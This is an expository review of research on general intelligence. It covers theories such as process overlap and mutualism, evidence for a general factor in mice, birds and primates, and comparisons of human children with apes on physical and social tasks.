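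Executive processes also act as bottlenecks. In Thomson's model, a strong process can make up for a weak one because the score is a sum. Kovacs and Conway instead multiply the chance of meeting a problem's executive demands by the chance of meeting its specific demands. Someone who meets the executive demands half the time can solve at most half the problems, however good their vocabulary or spatial ability. Success therefore depends on both executive and specific processes, which is close to a conjunctive rule but with a gradual cut-off.

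Working memory, which depends on executive processes, correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average, according to Burkart and colleagues. Kovacs and Conway's theory predicts such a link, but so does the view that working memory is itself the common cause. A more distinctive prediction is that test scores should correlate more strongly among people with weak executive processes, because that weakness limits them on more of the problems. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why many studies have found *g* to be stronger in low-scoring groups. They also hold that there are several executive processes and that none takes part in every test. If one process accounted for nearly all of the correlation between scores, their theory would be hard to distinguish from a common-cause theory.

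### Abilities that help each other grow

In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, test scores start out uncorrelated and become correlated as children develop. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient. The idea comes from ecology, where species in a lake can flourish together because they benefit one another.

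Each ability *xᵢ* grows towards a limit *Kᵢ* of its own, which might reflect the size or speed of the brain systems involved. The other abilities help it to grow further, and a number *Mᵢⱼ* sets how much ability *j* helps ability *i*:

> growth rate of *xᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢxᵢ*(Σ*Mᵢⱼxⱼ*)/*Kᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* sets the speed of growth and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ*Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. Each ability then stands at its own limit plus the help it receives from the others.

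The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew every limit independently, so that a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. When the abilities did not help each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every *M* was 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. The algebra shows why. With these numbers, each ability ends at

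> (*Kᵢ* + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05.

The same sum appears in all 16 abilities, so a person with a large sum does well at all of them. One person's sum may be large because of a high limit for memory, and another's because of a high limit for language. The abilities still correlated when the researchers let *M* vary and made about 5 per cent of its values negative, so that some abilities hindered others. When they made abilities help others in the same cluster more than those outside it, the simulation produced group factors like those in real tests.

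The model accounts for an old finding that tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. In the model, an ability's starting level and growth rate don't affect its final level, so early scores should be poor predictors of later ones. But infant tests' emphasis on motor control could also explain the finding.

A weakness of the model is that its results depend heavily on how strongly the abilities help each other. In the simulation, the limits average 3, and the abilities end at an average of 12 when *M* is 0.05. They would end at 30 if *M* were 0.06, and would grow forever if it were above about 0.067. Van der Maas and colleagues avoid such values because they consider endless growth unrealistic. Real minds would need either a fairly precise amount of mutual help or something else to curb growth.

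### Mice, chimpanzees and birds

Experiments on mice can test causes as well as correlations, because researchers can train one ability and see whether others improve. They first have to establish that mice have a positive manifold. Most of the studies use a battery of five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart, and navigating in a pool of water.

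Burkart and colleagues report that *g* generally accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in rodents. In the largest sample, 241 mice, the figure was 38 per cent. Five unrelated tasks would give about 25 per cent in a sample of that size, so the result is not due to chance. But 38 per cent corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.2. One study of 60 mice found no general factor. Another study tested 43 mice on 21 additional measures and concluded that *g* did not simply reflect fear, general activity or sharper senses.

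In the training experiment, 29 mice practised tasks that strained their working memory, and their general performance improved. The benefit was smaller when the practice required less selective attention. This result fits process overlap theory well, since improving an executive process should help on many tests. It would also fit a common cause if that cause is something like attention and training can change it.

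The studies of chimpanzees contradict each other. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed 15 tasks that 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children had completed for an earlier comparison of apes and humans. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children, and no *g* in either. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the same battery to 99 chimpanzees and found *g*. They estimated its heritability at 53 per cent, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

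Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Herrmann's group sorted the tasks into domains beforehand and tested whether the scores fit them, while Hopkins's group derived the factors from the scores. A general factor (*g*) appears in the scores of Hopkins's chimpanzees, but it seems to disappear if one "rotates" the factors, a standard step that makes each test load mainly on one factor. Herrmann's group also failed to find *g* in children, even though the other evidence for it in humans is strong, so their tests could have missed it in chimpanzees too.

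In a later analysis of Hopkins's data, the tasks' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so some tasks were almost unrelated to it. Hopkins's group had also left out the battery's social learning task, so we can't tell from their result whether chimpanzees with a high *g* are good at learning from others, the ability that matters most directly for culture.

Studies of other primates provide some support for a general factor. A first factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance among 30 rhesus macaques tested on six tasks, and Banerjee and colleagues found a general factor in 22 tamarins tested on 11 tasks.

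The evidence from birds is weaker than it looks from the reported percentages. In three studies that used six tasks each, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance among 11 bowerbirds, 34 per cent among 16 New Zealand robins and 27.5 per cent among another 21 bowerbirds. With so few birds, the first factor would typically account for 30 to 40 per cent even if the six tasks were unrelated. Whether every task loads positively on the factor is more informative than the percentage.

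A newer study, *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), is more convincing. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues tested 38 wild southern pied babblers, which live in groups in the Kalahari. The birds had to learn which of two coloured lids covered a mealworm, learn the opposite rule the next day, and reach a visible mealworm by walking round a transparent barrier. One factor accounted for 59.5 per cent of the variance in their scores. With three tasks and so few birds, chance would usually give a little over 40 per cent. Soravia and colleagues caution that a bird good at learning associations could do better on several such tasks without having any general intelligence.

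The babblers with lower general scores also produced more fledglings per year, so natural selection doesn't always favour higher general performance. It may act on particular abilities. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice and found that problem-solving and inhibitory control predicted survival, but a composite score for general intelligence did not. They also cite studies in which abilities trade off. Among Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays, birds that learned a rule quickly tended to be slower to learn its reverse.

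In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Animals do seem to have a positive manifold on average, but a much weaker one than humans. Ten human tests with a first factor of 40 per cent have an average correlation of 0.33. By the formula above, five animal tasks with an average correlation of 0.185 would give a first factor of 35 per cent, which is close to the human share partly because there are fewer tasks. Some of the gap in correlations may come from measurement error, since animals can be frightened, distracted or not hungry enough to try.

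Burkart and colleagues conclude that general intelligence probably exists in rodents and primates, but ask researchers to check that *g* predicts reasoning and flexible behaviour before equating it with general intelligence. Researchers have begun to do this in mice, but mostly not in primates. In a commentary published with the review, Arden and Zietsch deny that positive correlations alone are evidence of general intelligence. Franck Ramus goes further in *General intelligence is an emerging property, not an evolutionary puzzle* (2017). Burkart and colleagues ask how evolution could have produced general intelligence, and Ramus answers that they are assuming selection had to build a single thing. If general intelligence emerges from many abilities, each useful in its own right, it needs no evolutionary explanation of its own. The sampling, process overlap and mutualism theories all allow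 it to emerge in this way.

### Imitation, introspection and cooperation

Human intelligence tests rarely measure how well people copy others or work with them, although cumulative culture depends on both. Bentzen-Bilkvist, Migliano and Vinicius looked for a general factor behind three traits that researchers often treat as distinctively human: imitation, introspection and cooperation (*Behavioural Phenotypes and the Structure of Human Cognition*, 2016). To test introspection, they had 84 participants sit alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes and say whether they had enjoyed it. To test imitation, they had participants watch someone open a box with some unnecessary steps and then open it themselves. Participants also described pictures after hearing the experimenter do so, which showed whether they copied the experimenter's grammar. To test cooperation, they had participants play games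 in which they divided money with a stranger.

No measure of one trait correlated significantly with any measure of another. The first component of the eight measures accounted for 23.8 per cent of the variance. If the measures were unrelated, chance would still bring that share to about 19 per cent in a sample of 84 people, higher than the 12.5 per cent that Bentzen-Bilkvist and colleagues use for comparison.

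These results are weak evidence that the traits are independent. A study of 84 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The two measures of imitation did not correlate with each other either, so they may have been too crude to correlate with anything else. In the box task, 50 participants believed that one of the unnecessary steps was necessary, so copying it may have reflected a misunderstanding more than a tendency to imitate. Most of the measures also recorded what people liked or chose to do, and someone who chooses not to copy a pointless step may still be able to copy a difficult technique. Bentzen-Bilkvist and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results cannot rule out a general factor.

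### What *g* cannot show about species

Even if a single common cause, such as the speed of neurons, explained all of *g* among humans and among chimpanzees, it might not be what separates the two species. Their neurons could be equally fast on average, and humans could have some further ability that chimpanzees lack.

*g* could easily leave out an ability that human culture depends on, because factor analysis can only detect what varies within the sample. For example, almost every child learns to speak in grammatical sentences, and no chimpanzee does. If all humans were equally good at grammar, it would contribute nothing to human *g*, however much it contributed to human culture. People do differ somewhat on tests of grammar, but these differences are tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

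In the mutualism model, all the simulated people have the same values of *M* and differ only in their limits, so the differences in their general scores come entirely from the limits. If two species have limits that average 3, but *M* is 0.02 in one and 0.05 in the other, their abilities end at averages of 4.3 and 12. This gap comes entirely from how much the abilities strengthen each other, which does not vary between individuals in either species.

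We can place a chimpanzee and a child on one scale only if the tests relate to the underlying factor in the same way in both species. Herrmann and colleagues found that the same tasks grouped into two factors in chimpanzees and three in children. If that result is right, the total score would measure a different mixture of abilities in each species.

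## Whether species differ on one scale

The evidence for a single scale has to come from *G*, the factor computed from species averages. Among primates, those averages tend to rise and fall together. A recent theory proposes that the scale might measure information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its systems.

### How primates rank across many tasks

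Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, pooled decades of laboratory experiments on 24 genera of primates. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as working food off a bent wire, picking the odd object out of three, and remembering where an experimenter had hidden food. Laboratories had set these problems in different ways, so Deaner and colleagues compared genera only within each of 30 procedures. Their model treats performance as a sum of three parts:

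> performance = the genus's general ability + its special strength or weakness on that kind of problem + error.

The second part of the model would show any special strengths or weaknesses, for example if great apes were good with tools but ordinary at remembering. None was statistically significant. Without them, the model ordered 194 of 229 pairs of genera correctly (85 per cent), and restoring them did not increase that number. Great apes ranked above every other group.

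The 85 per cent is the share of pairs that the model put in the right order, and guessing would get half of them right. Later writers sometimes mistake it for the share of variance that *G* explains. The model was also tested on the same rankings that the researchers had used to fit it. The data are thin in places, with one chimpanzee, one gorilla and one orangutan each representing a whole genus in one memory procedure. None of the nine problems was social. Deaner and colleagues reject a one-dimensional ranking of intelligence, and claim only that some primates have an ability that helps with many kinds of problem.

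In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of five behaviours in 62 species: inventing something new, using tools, learning from others, deceiving others, and extracting hidden food. They corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. One factor accounted for over 65 per cent of the variance. By the formula for *g*, five measures with a first factor of 65 per cent have an average correlation of 0.56. That is about three times the average among individuals of the same species in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*.

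*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (Lefebvre, 2013) reports that diet and group size fell on a separate factor, and that the ranking of species agreed with the one from laboratory experiments. This is the best evidence for a single scale, partly because it includes learning from others, which culture depends on.

But a few species may produce much of the correlation. Lefebvre reports that common chimpanzees account for 60 per cent of all recorded primate innovations. Even after the correction for research effort, chimpanzees and orangutans are 4 and 3.5 standard deviations above the primate average. If they were as far above average on a second measure, the two measures would correlate at nearly 0.5 even if they were unrelated across the other 60 species. Great apes also rank highest in the laboratory study, so the agreement between the two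 studies may depend on the same few species. But capuchin monkeys also rank high on innovation, tool use and social learning, and their lineage split from that of the apes more than 40 million years ago. The three abilities therefore seem to have increased together more than once.

Abilities could rise and fall together across species without a common cause. Life in groups, for instance, might favour both cooperation and reasoning. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that evolution could act on. This objection does not rule out the single-axis model, which requires only that abilities rise and fall together. But if they do so only because the same conditions usually favour all of them, a lineage that lived under unusual conditions, as ours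 may have, could depart from the pattern.

### Brain size and neuron counts

If species do differ on one scale, brain size is an obvious candidate for its physical basis. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest experimental test, in which MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. It failed if it searched the old place. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder. When the cylinder was replaced with a transparent one, the animal had to go round to the opening instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and group size was a poor one.

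Brain size may not predict performance in all animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reports that it did among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. On the task with the moved food, monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance, though the comparison included very few birds and rodents.

Within primates the evidence is more consistent. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 analyses and found that cognition correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet and life history correlate with brain size relative to the body. But Lefebvre estimates that brain size accounts for only 13 to 18 per cent of the variance in primate innovation, tool use and social learning, after controlling for how closely the species are related. He suggests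 that a large brain may be necessary but not sufficient for these behaviours.

Brain volume is a crude measure because brains differ in how densely their neurons are packed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in the liquid. The approximate figures below come from her group and its collaborators. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate, and the raven figure is for the pallium, which includes the bird's counterpart of the cortex.

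| Species | Brain weight | Cortical neurons | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 5.6 billion | 1 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 16 billion | 11 million |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 6 billion | 15 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 90 g | 1.7 billion | 19 million |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion | 86 million |

An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a human's but has about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee's. The number of cortical neurons ranks humans above both, so it is a better candidate than brain weight for a single scale. But it may not rank humans above all animals, since Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. Whales could have the capacity for technology but lack technology because they have no hands, in which case cultural take-off depends on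 more than capacity.

### The theory of information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human intelligence came from a general increase in information capacity rather than from a new special ability such as grammar or understanding other minds. Most of what sets people apart, including language and mathematics, has to be learned, and a mind that stores more information and moves it faster can learn more in every field.

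Cantlon and Piantadosi also propose how the change could have come about. The number of cortical neurons depends on how many cells produce them before birth and how long production continues, which is longer in humans than in other primates. A modest genetic change could therefore have added neurons across most of the cortex and improved memory, learning and attention together. Theories with many special adaptations need a separate change for each, and they object that such lists of adaptations can explain anything.

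Their theory covers only differences between species. They make no claim about why some people are more intelligent than others, and they allow that those differences may have other causes. The theory therefore doesn't depend on whether *g* has a single cause. They derive three predictions from it: other species should partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, humans should have a measurable lead on very basic tasks, and small increases in capacity should bring new kinds of ability.

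### Partial success and measurable gaps

Other animals partly succeed at many tasks that researchers once thought only humans could do. One is comparing relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. Chimpanzees can match relations if they have first learned tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four also need a word for the relation.

In one study, a child and a bonobo both began learning to use a keyboard of symbols at three months old. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood something about word order, since it could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. But it had trouble with requests that named two objects, such as peas and sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute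 this to limited memory rather than a missing faculty of grammar.

Partial success is weak evidence for a single scale, because related species will share the beginnings of many abilities whether those abilities later improved together or separately. The bonobo's results count against the idea that only humans have any grasp of grammar, but they would also fit a model in which memory and grammar are separate scales.

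The second, more demanding prediction is that if the difference is general, humans should lead even on tasks that involve no language, tools or other people. Cantlon and Piantadosi collect many such comparisons, including these.

| Task | Other species | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the odd object of three: trials needed to reach 90% correct | Monkeys 3,508; chimpanzees 2,208 | 203 at age 3–5; 96 at age 6 |
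| Telling sequences apart: trials needed to reach 90% correct | Macaques 400 | 30 |
| Repeating a series of locations: longest series above chance | Baboons 3–4 | 6 |
| Learning to recognise pictures | Baboons 3,500–5,000 in 3–5 years | More than 2,500 in 5 hours |

Humans outperform other species on many kinds of task, which favours the theory, because a special ability for grammar or for understanding minds would not obviously help anyone choose the odd wooden block. But the size of the lead varies greatly. Young children learned the odd-object task about 11 times as fast as chimpanzees, whereas people could repeat sequences of locations at most twice as long as those baboons could repeat. One estimate puts human memory capacity at 50 times that of baboons. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that evolution doubled human information capacity, but don't derive any of these figures from a doubling.

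People also draw on their culture in laboratory tests. Someone who can think "pick the different one" has far less to remember than an animal learning from rewards. Cantlon and Piantadosi call this recoding, and acknowledge that it makes capacity hard to compare between species. Some of the gap may therefore be a result of cumulative culture rather than its cause. Training animals can also narrow the gap. After a year of practice at 200 trials a week, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people scored 80 per cent.

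### What a fourth item makes possible

The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate this with what a learner can find in the sequence ABAB as the learner's memory grows.

1. With two items, it has AB. Nothing has repeated.
2. With three, it has ABA. The first item has come back, but the sequence could be alternating, or it could be a mirror image that is now complete.
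3. With four, it has ABAB. The pair AB has occurred twice, so the learner can form the rule "repeat the pair" and apply it to CDCD.

The smallest repeating pattern with more than one part is a pair that occurs twice, which makes four items. On this account, a learner that can hold only three items in memory will never find the rule behind such a pattern, however long it practises. Adding a fourth item increases its memory by only a third but lets it learn a new class of rules.

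The number four depends on how the learner represents the pattern. An animal that learns "B follows A, and A follows B" can predict ABABAB indefinitely by remembering one item at a time, but it won't recognise CDCD as similar. An animal that compares each item with the one two places back will also recognise CDCD, and it needs to hold only three items. A learner needs to hold four only if it has to see both pairs at once.

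Cantlon and Piantadosi support the example with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that generates a sequence. For *abbabbabb*, it might find a program that pairs *b* with *b*, pairs *a* with the result, and repeats this three times. If we count each operation, letter and number as one piece, this program has seven pieces (repeat, pair, *a*, pair, *b*, *b*, 3), while the sequence has nine letters. The program is shorter, and it can also continue the sequence. For *abbabb*, the program still has seven pieces but the sequence has only six letters, so the shortest option is to memorise the letters without learning a rule.

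The researchers compared every possible short sequence with its shortest program. Programs generally became shorter than the data only once the model could use more than four or five items. Below that, even an ideal learner would find little structure in the world. The limit depends on which operations the model starts with, since a learner with a built-in operation for alternation could describe ABAB more briefly. The model shows that a gradual increase in memory can have a sudden effect, but it does not establish where the limit lies for a real animal.

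Animal memory is a problem for this account. Baboons can repeat up to four locations and chimpanzees can recall five numerals, so both should already be able to find the rules that need four items. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that relating four things to one another is harder than remembering four places. Children do take longer to learn this. One scheme that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite has children mastering relations among four items only at 11, though they themselves suggest an age between three and five. But if relating items is a further ability, the number of items an animal can hold in memory is not what separates it from us.

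They also draw on computer science, which classifies patterns by the memory needed to check them. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can check whether a string of any length keeps alternating between A and B. Such patterns are called regular languages. The same machine cannot check in general whether a run of As is followed by an equal number of Bs, because it would have to keep a count that has no upper limit. Human grammar seems to require patterns of this second kind. According to a theorem from the 1960s, a machine can recognise only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input. In base 2, log(log *n*) is only 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and 5 for one of about 4 billion. According to a second theorem, machines with sufficiently more memory, relative to the length of the input, can solve more problems.

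Both theorems are about how memory grows as the input gets longer, but a brain doesn't grow when it hears a longer sentence. Any machine with a fixed memory, however large, can recognise only regular languages, so strictly speaking human and chimpanzee brains are both limited to these. People can get past this limit with pen and paper, which add memory as they need it, and Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a way of storing capacity outside the head. But writing is a product of cumulative culture and came far too late to have started it. The theorems are best taken as an analogy, as are the artificial neural networks that Cantlon and Piantadosi mention. Some of these networks fail at certain tasks until they have billions of adjustable parameters, but improve smoothly with size on other tasks.

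### Ravens and apes

Corvids, the family that includes ravens, crows and jackdaws, are the hardest animals to place on any scale based on brain size. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave corvids the cylinder task, which tests motor self-regulation. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that the birds with larger brains performed better, yet the birds did as well as primates with far larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) extends the comparison to a wide range of tasks.

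Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that corvids pack their neurons about as densely as primates, and so have similar flexibility and learning rates. But density cannot be the scale, because ravens and macaques would both rank above humans. By the figures in the table, a gram of raven brain holds almost eight times as many cortical neurons as a gram of human brain. If the scale is the total number of neurons, humans rank first, but a raven has about a fifth as many as a chimpanzee and should perform like a monkey.

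The theory can explain some of the corvid results if capacity is measured by the number of neurons. Corvids did at least as well as macaques at learning nested sequences, and apes learned to match relations more readily than corvids. Corvids match apes most closely on the cylinder task, which is easy enough that two species could both score near the maximum and still differ greatly in capacity. Ravens' match with apes across a broad set of physical and social tasks is harder to explain this way.

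Birds also give a reason to separate invention from social learning. Ravens and crows score more than eight standard deviations above the average bird in innovation, according to Lefebvre. Yet researchers have recorded over 2,300 innovations by birds and fewer than 100 cases of wild birds learning from one another how to find or handle food. In primates, reports of the two are about equally common. Social learning may be harder to observe in birds. But if the difference is real, a group of species can be highly inventive with little social learning, as we would expect if the two abilities lie on separate axes.

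### Seven primates on the same tasks

Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind*, avoided the problems of pooled studies by using similar procedures to compare 99 individuals from seven species (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques). In 17 tasks across four domains, the animals had to resist a tempting but wrong response, remember where food was, follow it as the experimenter moved cups around, and work out which cloth or string would bring the food closer.

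The species' general level accounted for 17 per cent of the variance, strengths and weaknesses in particular domains accounted for another 17 per cent, and the remaining 66 per cent was error. Spider monkeys excelled with cloths and strings, orangutans excelled at resisting temptation, and the great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Amici and colleagues conclude that the primate mind is at least partly made up of separate abilities.

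Their model still includes a general factor. Its general and special parts are equally large, so a species' levels in any two domains should correlate at 17/(17 + 17), or 0.5. Five domains that correlate at 0.5 would give a first factor of 60 per cent, not far below the figure of over 65 per cent from the 62 species. The two studies differ more in how they describe these figures than in the figures themselves. A correlation of 0.5 is substantial, but it means a species' level in one domain predicts only a quarter of the variation in another.

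The estimate is also rough, because with only seven species the general share has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Different experimenters tested different species, and four of the six collected data in only one domain, so an apparent special strength could partly reflect who ran the test. When Amici and colleagues looked only at the three monkey species, which one person had tested, special strengths still accounted for 13 per cent. The four domains did not include social learning.

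Both this study and the larger ones depend on each task measuring the same ability in every species, which tasks with transparent barriers may not do. Amici and colleagues note that some species have trouble with clear plastic itself, so an animal that bumps into it may lack experience of the material instead of self-control. Parrots are among the animals best known for waiting to get a larger reward, yet Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, asked whether these birds are bad at the cylinder task or the task is a bad measure. A flawed test can hide a general factor by adding differences unrelated to ability. It can also make one appear where none exists, if apes do better on many tests simply because they have hands like the experimenter's and are used to being tested. Deaner and colleagues kept to primates partly because most of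 them see and handle objects in similar ways.

### One capacity or three

The definition of information capacity combines how much a mind can store, how fast it can handle information, and how well its systems share what they hold. One of these can be high while the others are low. A computer, for example, can have a large disk but a slow processor and a poor connection between the two.

Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly report that the number of items an individual can hold in working memory is independent of how long it can hold them. On one test, pigeons forget about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. On a simpler test with a single item, memory lasts about equally long in all the non-human primates, and perhaps in some birds. A species can also be fast at one kind of learning and slow at another. Lemurs quickly learn which of two objects brings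 a reward, and get faster with each new pair, but they are slow to reverse a learned choice, whereas apes are quick at both.

The theory could still be right if one biological change, such as a longer period of neuron production, raised storage, speed and sharing together. The three would then be distinct in principle but form one scale across species, much as height and arm length do across people. To test this, researchers would have to measure all three in many species, using tasks that leave little room for language or recoding, and check whether the three correlate. Existing studies of *G* do not do this, because their tasks mix the three in unknown proportions.

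Cantlon and Piantadosi also give a reason a species might need all three. They argue that better social reasoning or tool use would help little unless it could pass information to the systems for learning, memory and inference. A larger memory would likewise help little in a mind whose systems share information poorly. If strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another, information capacity would itself be conjunctive, requiring enough of all three.

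## Which abilities separate humans from other apes

If humans simply had more of one general ability than other apes, they should do better on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with human keepers. None of the participants had seen the tasks before.

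### The same tasks for children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Ten of the tasks were about physical objects. Participants had to remember where a reward was, follow it as the experimenter moved its hiding place, pick the larger of two quantities, tell from a noise which container held the reward, and use a stick to pull in something out of reach.

The other six tasks were social. Participants had to copy a solution they had just seen, find a reward from the experimenter's cues, show her where a reward was hidden, choose gestures that suited what she was paying attention to, follow her gaze, and work out what she was trying to do. The last two are classed as "theory of mind", the understanding of what others see, want, know or believe.

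| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children scored twice as high as the chimpanzees on the social tests, even though their physical scores were equal. If a single ability determined both kinds of score in the same way in every species, their social scores would have been equal too. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them. Under this "cultural intelligence hypothesis", children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, which leads to most other human advantages.

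However, children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes and tools. The averages were level only because chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, a single trial with a stick (74 per cent against 23). Without that task, the children would lead by about 80 to 63 on causes and tools, and by about 73 to 67 on the physical tasks as a whole. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

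About two-thirds of the difference between the children's and chimpanzees' social averages also comes from one test, copying, which had only three trials. The children led by an average of 20 points on the other two social scales, and all three species were about equally good at showing the experimenter where a reward was.

Guessing could hide part of a human lead on the physical tasks, because participants could get the right answer by guessing on nine of those ten tasks but only two of the six social ones. When participants who don't know the answer guess between two containers, half of them succeed, which halves any difference between groups. But a true lead of 38 points would still show up as 19, and the children showed no lead on the physical tasks.

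### Human experimenters and human upbringing

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, object that the children were tested by a member of their own species and the apes were not. This should matter little in tasks with cups and sticks, but a great deal in tasks involving another individual. The children also heard spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have unintentionally cued them, while the apes were alone behind a barrier. Apes can learn a great deal from familiar apes, and de Waal and colleagues cite experiments in which techniques passed accurately within and between groups.

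In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues point out that parents and instructions were present for the physical tasks too, so neither can explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The experimenter's species could explain it, but where possible, the researchers had chosen social tasks on which apes in earlier studies did about as well with humans as with other apes. The apes were also bolder than the children around unfamiliar people and objects. Boesch himself had surveyed earlier studies and concluded that human experimenters did not seem to account for the human lead.

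The reply is less reassuring for copying, because Herrmann and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared a human demonstrator with an ape demonstrator, although it found no difference. They also describe the result as a preference, since children more often follow the exact method they are shown, while apes often prefer their own. A score of 10 per cent may therefore understate what a chimpanzee could copy if it had a reason to.

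Upbringing is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that comparisons of children with apes mix up the effects of species and experience, because the children grow up with European styles of social interaction and the apes do not. Tomasello and Call (2008) defend the comparisons, arguing that captive apes show no sign of having fewer cognitive skills than wild ones and that apes raised by humans may have more. But if a human upbringing improves an ape's scores, some of the gap between apes and children comes from upbringing.

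The children's social lead is probably real, but results from other animals also make its size uncertain. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people bred them to live with humans. In *The lemur baseline*, seven species of apes, monkeys and lemurs, including the mouse lemur, whose brain weighs about 2 grams, differed on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. Perhaps only humans evolved social skills far beyond the ordinary primate level. Or perhaps the social tasks measure how well an animal is attuned to people, and so miss differences among primates that matter in their own groups.

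### Why the children were two and a half

Herrmann and colleagues chose children who were old enough to do the tasks but too young to have had much teaching. At that age children do about as well as chimpanzees on physical tasks, so a critic can say that the equal scores result from the choice of age. Four-year-olds might have outscored the chimpanzees on every task, as the single-axis model predicts.

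The choice of age could explain why children and apes had equal physical scores, but not why their social scores differed. If one ability determined both scores, children at an age when they match apes on physical tasks would also match them on social tasks.

In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave nine social and five physical tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, in groups aged about two, three and four. On the physical tasks, the two-year-old children did no better than the apes, the three-year-olds did better, and the four-year-olds did much better. On the social tasks, the children did better at every age, and the gap grew as they got older. Three further tests of attention and motivation found no difference between children and apes.

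The critic is therefore right that the equality on physical tasks is temporary. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, children pull ahead because they learn from other people. But a general ability that matures after age two would produce the same pattern, and so would language, which children acquire rapidly in those years.

The apes' upbringing may also have lowered their physical scores. Most were orphans, and when Wobber and colleagues compared 13 orphans with 13 apes raised by their mothers, the orphans did as well on the social tasks but worse on the physical ones. A typical chimpanzee might therefore compare better with a child on physical tasks than these results suggest.

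### Working memory

The test batteries cover many abilities briefly. More focused studies can show whether other apes have an ability to a lesser extent (a gap of degree) or lack it however long they train (a gap of kind).

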